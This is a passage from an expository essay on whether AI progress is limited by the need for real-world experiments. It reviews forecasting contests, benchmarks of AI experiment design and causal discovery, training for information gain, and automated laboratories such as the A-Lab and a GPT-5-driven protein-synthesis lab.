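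Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. This assumes that the returns to research stay near the levels estimated from past data and that no other bottleneck appears. Training time could be a bottleneck, since a large run can take three months or more. A developer that had to finish one run before starting the next could complete at most four such runs a year, though it could also keep improving a model after its main run.

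*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats computing power for experiments, computing power for training, and data as possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves both kinds of computing power out of its model, though it acknowledges that they could prevent an intelligence explosion. Forecasts from such a model therefore can't show that better thinking would overcome a shortage of experiments.

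### Forecasting from the same public facts

Forecasting contests test what reasoning can achieve without new experiments. People and AI systems answer the same questions about future events, using mainly public information. In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools.

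AI systems have improved rapidly since then. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI forecasting programs, or bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in the summer. The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. In the individual rankings, though, professionals took the top four places in the summer and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

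Bots also did well in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and machines. Robert de Neufville reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that in late August 2026, with the summer contest still under way, a bot was in first place, followed by two people, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close.

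A third comparison, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from those. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its complaint about the old human data is reasonable.

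Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because AI has caught up with teams of trained people without clearly passing them. But they also believed that people were already close to the best possible performance. A tie is weak evidence for that, because programs that improved by almost 20 points in a year may keep improving past the human level.

A contest can also miss a real difference in skill. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, given all the public evidence. A common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The ideal forecast of 70 per cent has an expected score of 0.21, which better reasoning can't reduce, and a forecast of 60 per cent has an expected score of 0.22. With the usual standards of 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power,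 it would take about 660 such questions to show which forecaster was better. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covered 297 scored questions and used a different scoring rule, but chance creates the same difficulty.

There is some evidence that the benefits of better thinking are limited. Some ForecastBench questions include the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 scored worse than the prices they were given, and none reliably beat them. Market prices may already reflect most of what anyone could work out from public information. They may also reflect private information that the forecasters lacked, in which case the comparison is weaker evidence of a limit on reasoning.

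An agent making plans needs to forecast what would happen if it acted differently, which these contests mostly don't test. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on "if this, then what" questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Even a correct answer to such a question may not identify a cause. A bad economy might help the opposition win an election and then continue afterwards, so that an opposition victory predicts a bad economy without causing it. Similarly, hidden severity made the helpful drug in the first section look harmful.

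The institute is studying causal forecasts with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the results differ. A program that did well would show some skill at reasoning about causes, but the researchers would still have to find out whether that skill carried over to politics.

Forecasters also do badly at predicting AI progress. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. AI had solved one by November. Forecasters who do well on ordinary questions may not do well at predicting developments that have few precedents.

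### Skills that need practice

An AI can practise forecasting on thousands of past questions with known answers. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that no such practice material exists for most other skills. People have written a great deal about negotiating and running a company, for example, but there are few step-by-step records of anyone doing either. Reed compares training an AI on such writing to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Learning more efficiently would reduce the number of examples an AI needs, but it wouldn't help where there are none.

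Reed doesn't think simulation can make up for slow experiments either. To simulate how customers will respond to a new product, an AI would need to know preferences that they may reveal only once they can buy it. An AI practising in simulation might also learn to satisfy an inaccurate test. Reed reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test of programming ability. He concludes that AI systems will have to learn most skills by working in the real economy, which takes time and requires other people's cooperation.

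Reed's argument is strongest for skills that depend on how particular people will respond. It is weaker where an AI can apply what it has learned from another activity, as a person negotiating their first treaty may draw on experience of bargaining over a salary. He also doubts that an AI company could develop a system that learns very quickly after its release, because the company would need a wide range of real problems to find out which learning method worked best. But the company might not need examples of every skill if practice on some kinds of problem improved learning on others.

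In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says he thinks that AI systems will often have to learn inside real organisations, and that this limits how fast they can improve. He says it would count against his view if skills learned in games transferred strongly to open-ended tasks, or if simulations became truly convincing. In the same piece, Cotra worries that AI companies could build a flexible learner almost entirely from simulations and their own internal work, and that its abilities would then surprise everyone else. Both think transfer is hard to measure, partly because outsiders don't know what a company has trained its systems on.

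Narayanan adds that the harm mistakes cause matters as well as the supply of data. A reader can correct an error in an AI's research report, but an AI that books flights or buys goods can lose its user's money. People are therefore likely to give an AI fewer chances to practise the tasks where its mistakes would do the most harm.

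## How good are current AI systems at designing experiments?

Experiments help an agent only if it picks ones that can answer its question. Most tests of AI systems don't measure that skill, because the system only has to draw a conclusion from evidence it is given. In 2026 several research groups built simulated worlds in which an AI system has to collect the evidence itself. The researchers know the rules of each world, so they can check the system's experiments as well as its answer.

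### Finding direct causes on a budget

The most detailed of these tests is *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, November 2026), which gave 13 language models a simulated population with a set of variables and an outcome. The model had to find which variables affected the outcome directly, and by how much. The variables had meaningless names, so it couldn't rely on what it had read about similar problems. It had a fixed budget for observations and experiments. Experiments used more of the budget, but let the model set one or more variables to chosen values and compare two randomly assigned groups. The models made 6,727 attempts, 3,802 of them at linear tasks, where every effect is a straight line, and 2,925 at nonlinear tasks, where effects on the outcome can be curved.

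A small invented task with three variables, kav, rim and zol, shows the usual mistake. Raising kav by 1 raises rim by 0.8. Raising rim by 1 raises zol by 0.5 and the outcome by 1.5. There are no other effects, so the right answer is rim alone, the only variable that affects the outcome directly. The model first collects some observations, in which all three variables rise and fall with the outcome. It then experiments on each variable in turn, and can leave the other two alone or hold them fixed.

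| Variable the model raises by 1 | Change in outcome, others left alone | Change in outcome, others held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| kav | 1.2 | 0 |
| rim | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| zol | 0 | 0 |

If the model doesn't hold the other variables fixed, it correctly rules out zol, but kav looks like a direct cause. Kav affects the outcome only through rim, and holding rim fixed would have shown this. The mistake is easy to make because the experiment on kav is properly randomised and correctly shows that kav affects the outcome, but it doesn't show whether the effect is direct. Liu and colleagues use "controlled" only for experiments that hold the other variables fixed. "Isolating" is a clearer name, since random assignment already makes both kinds of experiment controlled in the usual sense.

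Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-tier model from Anthropic, could usually interpret isolating experiments that others had run. Given their results for every variable, it found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 tasks. Given results from experiments that left the other variables alone, it was right in 9 of the same 15, even though it could have obtained more evidence. With only 15 tasks, chance may explain part of the gap. But the model also ran no isolating experiments in 15 further attempts in which researchers told it the whole causal structure and asked only for the size of each effect.

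A larger budget didn't change this habit much. In the linear tasks, 125 times as much money raised the success rate from 17 to 78 per cent, but the agent ran isolating experiments only at the largest budget, and then in only 15 per cent of attempts. It spent the extra money testing more variables. The share of errors caused by never testing a variable fell from 90 per cent to zero, while the share caused by leaving the other variables alone rose from 6 to 81 per cent. The success rate could still rise because in many of the tasks no variable works through another, so an experiment that leaves the others alone still gives the right answer. In the nonlinear tasks, the same increase raised the success rate from 10 to 73 per cent and the typical number of isolating experiments from 4 to 14.

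Limiting how much the agent could buy at once was a cheaper way to improve its results. It raised success from 21 to 64 per cent, and the share of attempts with an isolating experiment from 22 to 73 per cent. The best limit was 7 cases, close to the 6.6 required by the 16s²/d² rule from the shop example. The limit in effect set a sensible sample size for the agent, which had been spending too much on single tests.

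A written five-step procedure also partly worked. Three models that had never run an isolating experiment ran an average of 2.7 to 4.5 per task with the procedure, and succeeded in 87, 73 and 40 per cent of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got all 15 of a fixed set of linear tasks right without it. Two other models that ran isolating experiments unprompted succeeded in only 60 and 53 per cent, so running such experiments isn't enough. A model also has to test every candidate with enough cases.

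### Missing evidence or unused evidence?

Liu and colleagues traced each error to the first step at which the model went wrong. They attribute 94.4 per cent of errors in the linear tasks and 84.5 per cent in the nonlinear ones to poor experiment design, meaning that the model had never run an experiment that could settle whether the variable was a direct cause. In most of the linear cases, it hadn't experimented on that variable at all.

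The 94.4 per cent figure mostly reflects Claude Sonnet 4.6, which made 2,876 of the 3,091 such errors among the four models with at least 20 each. In the nonlinear tasks, eight stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, typically ran between 5 and 12 isolating experiments per task without being told to, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically ran none. However, a model's price tier was a poor guide to its performance. On a harder set of tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 10 times out of 11 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 4 times out of 11, although the two did not face the same tasks.

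The calculation also leaves out the observations that the models bought. In the invented task, a model could rule out kav without any experiment, by comparing members of the population with the same value of rim and seeing that kav then makes no difference to the outcome. Liu and colleagues ran this kind of analysis on the data each model had bought. When they counted the questions it settled as answerable, the share of errors due to missing evidence fell from 94 to 31 per cent. In most of the other errors, the model had bought the data it needed but had not worked out the answer.

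The language models had access to enough information to do much better. A simple program that screens the variables and then runs one isolating experiment on each found exactly the right causes in 296 of 300 trials on the standard budget. A program that only analysed observations did equally well on a fifth of that budget. On the same kinds of task, six language models together succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts, with budgets at least as large as the standard one. Most of their shortfall therefore came from limited skill. A better model, or the same model with a short program to call on, could make up that part without any more access to the world.

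### Discovering unfamiliar laws

In the causal tasks, the model at least knows which variables exist. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) made the problem harder by asking models to find the laws of motion in 22 simulated worlds with strange physics. In one world, the force between particles fades unusually fast with distance, and in another, invisible masses pull on the visible ones. The model has up to 16 rounds in which to release particles, choose when to measure them, and see slightly noisy results. It must then explain the law in words and write a program that predicts how new particles will move. It passes only if the predictions are accurate and another AI model, using a human-written rubric, judges the explanation nearly complete.

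In tests in May 2026, the best model was Claude Opus 4.7. It passed half the worlds at least once in five attempts, but only 26 per cent of its individual attempts succeeded. GPT-5.5 passed 36 per cent of the worlds in five attempts.

To separate the choice of experiments from the analysis, Wiemann and colleagues also had a program choose the particles' starting positions at random. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better with their own experiments than with random ones. Claude Opus 4.7 kept improving as it got more rounds, while GPT-5.5 learned more from the first few rounds but its pass rate didn't improve significantly after the fourth. The open-source models did about as well with random experiments as with their own.

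Two runs by Claude Opus 4.7 in the same world show how a bad choice of experiments can entrench an error. The force in this world switches between attraction and repulsion in a cycle of four time units. In the successful run, the model measured particles over long periods, saw them change direction, and worked out that the force varied with time. In the failed run, it guessed from the particles' early motion that the force was constant, then ran shorter and shorter experiments. In the first tenth of a time unit, the force weakens by only about 1 per cent, which the noise would hide, so a constant force and a cycling one would produce almost the same result. The model became more confident with each experiment, though these experiments had an expected information gain of almost zero about whether the force varied with time.

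Wiemann and colleagues attribute failure mainly to insufficient experimentation, but their breakdown of 50 failed runs only partly supports this. In 15 runs, the main problem was that the model never considered the right kind of law. In 10, it was numerical trouble when particles came very close together. In 9, the model failed to design experiments that could distinguish rival explanations, and in 3 it stopped too soon. Claude Opus 4.7 classified the failures, including its own, so the breakdown is only a rough guide.

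The most common failure is not considering the correct explanation, and more data would help less with this than with the other failures. In the world with invisible masses, neither model proposed that they existed. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times as large as the visible masses could explain, and dismissed it as noise and chaos. As with the active learners described earlier, asking good questions is of limited use to an agent that doesn't have the true hypothesis on its list.

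### Exploring without a question

A scientist often has to notice something odd before there is a question to investigate. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether AI models can do this. The researchers put 12 models in a simulated room with balls and boxes and told them to explore freely. In 14 of the 15 scenes, the researchers had changed one law of physics without telling them. The models could push, throw and hold objects, and build equipment such as a pendulum or a weighing platform. A discovery counted only if the model's report stated the altered law correctly and its experiments supported every claim.

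GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7 per cent of its runs, and the other 11 models made none. Claude Opus 5 identified the law equally often, but never with adequate support. GPT-6 Astra's experiments supported what it reported in 97.6 per cent of runs, but it usually reported only part of the law, for example that two red balls attract each other but not how the attraction depends on distance.

One of the model's successes shows what good design looks like. In that scene, a red ball turned blue and a blue ball turned red when they collided. The model saw that colliding balls might exchange colours, or each might flip to the other colour. Both rules fit every collision between a red ball and a blue one, so the model collided two red balls, which would stay red under the exchange rule and turn blue under the flip rule. They stayed red, which ruled out the flip rule.

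Other models often ignored the clue. In another scene, a force pushed the red ball north but paused whenever the model pushed or threw something. GPT-6 Astra saw the ball start moving unexpectedly, dropped its planned test and investigated. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and carried on with its plan.

A higher turn limit didn't help GPT-6 Astra, which stopped after about 40 turns whether the limit was 100 or 500. Telling it that the laws might have changed, and giving it a clue about the scene, raised its discovery rate to 28.6 per cent. Taking away its ability to build equipment cut the rate to 4.8 per cent. The low score was therefore partly due to a lack of direction, but the model failed in most runs even with this help.

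The 15th scene had ordinary physics. An AI judge rejected 36 per cent of the models' reports on it, because they claimed an altered law or explained something without good evidence. DeepSeek-Flash, for instance, concluded that a grey tile had low friction because a ball travelled further on it after an equal push. But the ball was already moving before each push, so a difference in starting speed could have caused the difference in distance.

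In *Look Before You Leap* (May 2026), Ye, Shi and colleagues measured how much of an unfamiliar place a model explores when it has no task. They listed the important places, objects and possible actions in text simulations of a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game, and counted the share each model found in 100 steps. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5 per cent on average, GPT-4.1 49.3 per cent, and the small open model Qwen3-4B 28.5 per cent.

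Ye and colleagues then gave each explorer's notes to Qwen3-4B and had it do tasks in the same places. Claude Opus 4.5's notes raised Qwen3-4B's success rate by 8.6 percentage points, while Qwen3-4B's own notes lowered it by 2.2. Good's theorem about free evidence covers only ideal agents, and a weak model evidently can't always ignore poor notes, although a loss this small could partly be chance.

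### Learning the rules of a game

The fastest recorded improvement is on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI system enters unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and has to learn the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79 per cent on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes the foundation's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

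A setup here is the software that shows the model the state of the game, carries out its moves, and determines how much of the earlier play it can still see. The model needs this software because it can only read input and write output. The standard setup is the same for every model, so the scores are comparable. An adapted setup suits the way a particular model works, so it better shows what that model can do when prepared for the task. The 30-point gap for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore measures the effect of the surrounding software. Similarly, a simple spending limit tripled success in the causal tasks.

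This progress suggests that the other results are dated. Wiemann and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and much stronger models have since appeared. But a high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that a model would do well in the other tests. In ARC-AGI-3, a player sees the effect of each move at once and can often tell from its progress whether it has understood the rules. The model that wrongly settled on a constant force got no such sign of whether it was right.

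### Training models to ask better questions

Developers can train a model to choose informative experiments by rewarding it for expected information gain. The training task is usually Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon et al., 2026) describes a version with 200 animals. At a given point in a game, the model being trained writes eight different questions, reasoning before each. A larger model, GPT-5, estimates the answer to each question for every animal. A program uses these answers to calculate each question's expected information gain, and training makes the model more likely to produce the reasoning and questions that scored above the average of the eight.

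At the start of a game, the question "Is it an otter?" has an expected information gain of only 0.045 bits, but the answer would provide 7.6 bits if the animal were an otter. Rewarding the model for the information it actually gained would therefore sometimes reward a lucky guess. Kriz and colleagues found that rewarding the expected gain instead generally trained the model better.

A small Gemma 4 model trained on games about animals also solved more games about plants, celebrities and countries, according to results reported in October 2026. Some earlier systems instead calculate the expected gains during the game, but one of them took 61 times as long per game.

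In July 2026, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues reported in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* that combining a similar reward with one for guessing correctly more than doubled the success rate of a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). For a model twice that size, the success rate rose by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants.

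Rewarding a model for one question at a time can lead it to miss the best plan. Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026) note in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* that always asking the most informative next question may take longer than the best strategy for the whole game. Their benchmark computes that best strategy, so it can count how many extra questions a model needs. Kriz and colleagues tried rewarding the information from two successive questions. One of their tasks included a measurement that was useless at first but showed which later measurements would be informative. The model trained with the two-question reward learned to take that measurement and did much better. The improvement in ordinary Twenty Questions was smaller.

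It is less clear whether the skill carries over to different tasks. Hartmann and colleagues took models trained on Twenty Questions and tested them, without further training, in simulated medical interviews, where a model questions a patient before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 46.7 to 47.6 per cent for the smaller model and from 54.1 to 54.2 for the larger. Kriz and colleagues got bigger gains, but they first trained a separate model on a medical version of the game, in which it had to identify a disease. Its questions then led to the right answer in 94.7 per cent of 95 skin cases, up from 90.5 (four more cases), and in 90.2 per cent of 92 cases from other specialties, up from 84.8 (five more).

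In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (November 2026), Li, Chang and Garcia found that training a model to ask informative questions helped it on the kind of puzzle it was trained on, but not on a new kind. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a program that always asks the question with the highest expected information gain. In one task, there are three hidden electronic circuits, each with eight possible inputs, and the model can check 18 of the 24 outputs and has to deduce the rest. Training raised its success rate on this task from 0 to 93 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent when it imitated a program that asked random questions. When they trained the model on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on a third, it did no better than before training, and in one case did worse.

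They also found that good questions weren't always enough. In a film recommendation task, a model trained only to copy the program's questions gathered useful evidence about a user's tastes, but picked the user's best film only 8.5 per cent of the time. When it was also trained to write down what it had inferred about the user after each answer, it picked the best film 34.5 per cent of the time.

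Ordinary training can even make models worse at exploring. After Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only to complete tasks, its share of discoveries in free exploration fell from 28.5 to 18.8 per cent. Alternating this training with a reward for exploration reversed the effect and raised task success from 73.9 to 77.2 per cent, or to 79.5 per cent when the model could explore first. All of these training experiments used small models, so they don't show how much the largest ones would gain or how widely the skill would generalise.

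### Hidden causes, real costs and open questions

The model can see every variable in Liu and colleagues' tasks. As they point out, a hidden cause would mislead the agent only when the agent can't set the suspected variable itself and has to rely on observations, like the analyst of the hospital's files. An agent with limited access to the world would often be in that position.

The downsides of experimenting are artificial too. In the causal tasks, the model knows in advance how much of its budget each observation or experiment will use, and a wasted one does no other harm. Results arrive immediately, and there are no observers who might react. Outside a simulation, the agent may have to guess how much a delay or being noticed would hurt it before it can judge whether an experiment is worth running. None of the tests here measures how well a model makes that guess.

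The questions are also narrower than those in most research. Even in free exploration, a model investigates a few objects and one altered law, and the judge has the correct answer. A researcher studying a disease or an economy must first decide what to measure, and no one already knows the correct answer.

Training on expected information gain is also limited, because somebody has to list the possible answers before a program can calculate the reward. Kriz and colleagues trained one model on a list that contained only mammals, then tested it on all kinds of animals. "Is it a mammal?" earned no reward in training, since the answer was always yes. The model did worse on non-mammals than before training, and even on mammals it did worse than a model trained on a broader list.

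## What have automated laboratories shown?

The AI systems in the last section ran their experiments in simulations, but a self-driving laboratory works on real materials. Software chooses an experiment, often by the Bayesian methods described earlier, and robots carry it out by mixing the ingredients and heating or incubating them. An instrument measures the result. The software then updates its hypotheses or statistical model and chooses the next experiment.

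*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) describes an early robot scientist that Ross King and his colleagues built to work out what certain yeast genes do. Yeast makes some of its amino acids in a series of steps, each with its own enzyme, and each enzyme depends on a gene. The robot had strains of yeast that each lacked one gene, and it had to match the genes to the steps. Suppose yeast turns chemical A into B, and then B into C, which it needs to grow. If the robot adds B, a strain without the first enzyme will grow but a strain without the second will not. If it adds C, both strains will grow, so the result doesn't show which enzyme is missing.

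The robot's choices reached the same accuracy for about a third of the cost of always running the cheapest experiment, and about a hundredth of the cost of choosing at random. The robot did about as well as people. But its task was to rediscover what biologists already knew, as the team's *Proof of Principle Experiments* explains. A person also had to carry plates to and from the incubator, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Robot scientist outperforms humans in lab* (2004). King said that hiring human biologists would probably have been better value than a later robot, Adam, according to Discover's *I, for One, Welcome Our New Robot Scientist Overlords*.

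*A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and Gusev, 2020) described a robot that moved around a laboratory in Liverpool and operated the instruments itself. It searched for mixtures that would help a catalyst use light to release hydrogen from water. Using Bayesian optimisation to adjust ten variables, it ran 688 experiments in eight days and found mixtures six times as active as the ones it started with. The University of Liverpool's *Experiment too big?* puts the number of possible experiments at more than 98 million, so the robot tried about one in 142,000 and relied on similar mixtures performing similarly.

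ChemistryViews reports that a person might have needed months for the same search, but the team took about two years to set up the robot. For this one project, working by hand would probably have been quicker. The robot saves time only if the team or other laboratories can reuse the set-up.

### Measured acceleration

Researchers measure how much the software's choices help by comparing them with another way of choosing experiments on the same problem. The acceleration factor is the number of experiments the other method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the software needs. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues collected 33 published values in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025), ranging from 1.3 to 100. The median is 6, and the middle half lie between 3 and 18. For example, someone who tests recipes at random needs 69 tests for an even chance of finding one in the best 1 per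 cent. With an acceleration factor of 6, the software would need about 12.

The factor varies so much partly because it depends on the target the two methods have to reach. In one search for tough mechanical structures, it was 18 for one target and 56 for a more demanding one. It also tends to be larger when there are more variables, because random tests then cover the possibilities more thinly.

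Only 7 of the 33 values come from physical experiments run for the comparison. The rest come from replaying old data or from computer models. Adesiji and colleagues examined 111 studies of self-driving laboratories, and only about 40 per cent reported any comparison. Laboratories may be less likely to publish disappointing comparisons, so the median could be too high.

Random choice is also a weak baseline, and few studies have compared the software with people. In one simple task, finding the best temperature for making a material, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed 10. In another task, with ten variables, 50 expert chemists got yields 15 per cent higher than the software in the first five experiments. The software overtook them by the fifteenth experiment, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. The chemists' knowledge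 seems to have helped most at the start, before the software had enough data to learn from.

Adesiji and colleagues found that the software's lead over random testing usually peaks after 10 to 20 experiments per variable, or 100 to 200 experiments for a search with ten variables. By then the software has found most of the available improvement, and random testing slowly catches up.

### When a laboratory misreads its results

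Well-chosen experiments can still lead an automated laboratory to the wrong conclusions. The best-known case is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 attempted in 17 days.

The researchers chose target materials that computer calculations predicted would be stable. A program trained on published recipes suggested up to five recipes for each target. Robots mixed and heated the powders, then measured the product by X-ray diffraction, which produces a pattern of scattered X-rays that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Other software worked out which materials could have produced the pattern. If the target seemed to make up less than half of the product, the laboratory tried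 another recipe.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined all 41 materials and two more that the A-Lab's researchers had made with human help. They concluded that none was new. They argue that about two thirds were probably known materials in which two elements share the same positions at random, whereas in the predicted materials each element had its own positions. The two arrangements can produce almost the same X-ray pattern, especially when the elements have similar numbers of electrons. In other cases, a mixture of known materials fitted the pattern better than the predicted material did.

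Repeating the same X-ray measurement on hundreds of samples does little to tell the random and regular arrangements apart. A chemist who suspected the random arrangement would look for small extra peaks that only the regular one produces, or use a different technique. Misreading a result can also end the search early, because the A-Lab stops trying new recipes once it seems to have made the target.

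Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later explained in *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the laboratory's prediction software, not necessarily new to science. They removed one material that had mistakenly been included in the software's training data. After checking the remaining 40 by hand, they confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive.

The correction withdraws the strong claim of novelty, but the two groups still count success differently. Szymanski and colleagues count making a version of the target whose atoms are arranged partly at random as a success. Leeman and colleagues don't consider that a discovery if chemists already knew of that version. An agent that only needed a material with certain properties might be able to use either that version or the predicted structure. To find out whether the predicted structure exists, it would have to tell the two apart.

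The corrected results also show how much the laboratory relied on earlier human work. Of the 36 successes, 30 came from recipes based on published ones, and the other six came from the laboratory's own learning. Only 30 per cent of the 353 recipes it tried produced their target.

The A-Lab avoided some experiments by learning from earlier ones. It recorded 88 reactions between pairs of substances and used them to skip recipes whose results it could already infer. For some targets, this ruled out up to 80 per cent of the possible recipes. In one case, the first ingredients formed two intermediate substances that had little tendency to react further. The software chose ingredients that avoided them, and the yield rose by about 70 per cent.

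### Giving a language model a laboratory

Most of these systems used software built for one kind of search. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues instead connected OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the company Ginkgo Bioworks. The task was to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This process makes proteins without living cells by adding DNA, salts, sugars and other chemicals to an extract of the machinery inside cells. The best amount of one ingredient can depend on the amounts of the others.

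GPT-5 designed experiments on plates with 384 small wells, usually testing 78 mixtures four times each. A program checked that the robots could carry out each design. The robots then filled the wells, left the reactions to run for about 20 hours, and measured how brightly they glowed, because the test protein is fluorescent. GPT-5 analysed the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next round. In six months the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, 29,527 of them in the six main rounds.

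The best mixture produced protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698. The table compares the earlier record with two of GPT-5's mixtures. Researchers set the earlier record in small tubes, but the robots tested mixtures in plates with 384 wells, where the reactions get less oxygen.

| Mixture | Cost per gram, tubes | Protein in tubes (g/L) | Protein in 96-well plates (g/L) | Protein in 384-well plates (g/L) |
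|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous record | $698 | 2.39 | not reported | about 0.25 |
| Cheapest in tubes | $422 | 3.04 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Good in all three | $430 | 3.04 | 1.52 | 0.72 |

The two new mixtures produced the same amount of protein in tubes, but the second produced more than twice as much in both kinds of plate. The robots' plate results were therefore a poor guide to which mixture would work best in tubes, and the researchers had to retest promising mixtures in larger vessels, partly by hand. They also tried another of the best mixtures on 12 other proteins. It clearly produced six of them, and a more sensitive test detected nine.

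It is hard to tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5's choices. A litre of the cheapest mixture cost about $1,283, compared with $1,676 for the earlier record. About five-sixths of the difference came from using less cell extract and DNA, and the laboratory's standard procedure fixed both amounts. GPT-5 could choose the other ingredients, and it found combinations that produced 27 per cent more protein even with less extract and DNA.

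Before the fourth round, the researchers also improved the extract and the DNA, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. Performance then jumped, but the results don't show how much each change contributed. To separate these effects, the researchers could have given the same improved ingredients to an ordinary Bayesian optimisation program and compared the results.

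Only two of the 480 plates GPT-5 designed in the main rounds had fundamental flaws. In one, a unit conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose, which cannot make protein on their own. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that people still had to improve the procedures and handle the ingredients.

### Better first guesses

An AI can also reduce the number of experiments by proposing better candidates before the first test. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's models could design new proteins using reasoning and ordinary computer code. In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. According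 to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), 35 of the 322 designs (10.9 per cent) attached to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised program for designing proteins, reported a success rate of 19 per cent. The two figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough.

Success rates for individual targets varied widely around the average. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists 18 successes for one target, 8, 5 and 3 for the next three, and 1 for the last. If each target had about 64 designs, a laboratory would need to test about seven designs for a 90 per cent chance of at least one success on the easiest target, but nearly 150 on the hardest.

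The models did much better when they started from proteins that already worked. In a second test, they redesigned the parts of small antibody fragments that attach to a target, and 128 of the 182 new versions attached. Of 272 redesigned pieces of five medical antibodies, 179 could still attach to their targets. As with AlphaFold, a large stock of earlier measurements can replace many new ones. But before a protein that attaches to its target could become a medicine, researchers would still have to test whether it is stable, safe and effective.

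### Delays, breakdowns and noisy measurements

Chemical reactions and living cells set a minimum time for each round of experiments, but the other work in a round can take much longer. In the GPT-5 project, most reactions ran for 20 hours, yet the six rounds took six months, and even the last three took about three weeks each. Running many plates in parallel gave more information per round, but people and robots still needed time to prepare and process them.

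Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that a jammed rack, a spilled sample or a missing ingredient can stop the A-Lab overnight. When the robots can't recover, the system alerts a graduate student, who may try to fix the problem remotely using the laboratory's cameras. Sisson also reports that the A-Lab gets through experiments at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. This speed is separate from the acceleration factor, which measures how few experiments the lab needs.

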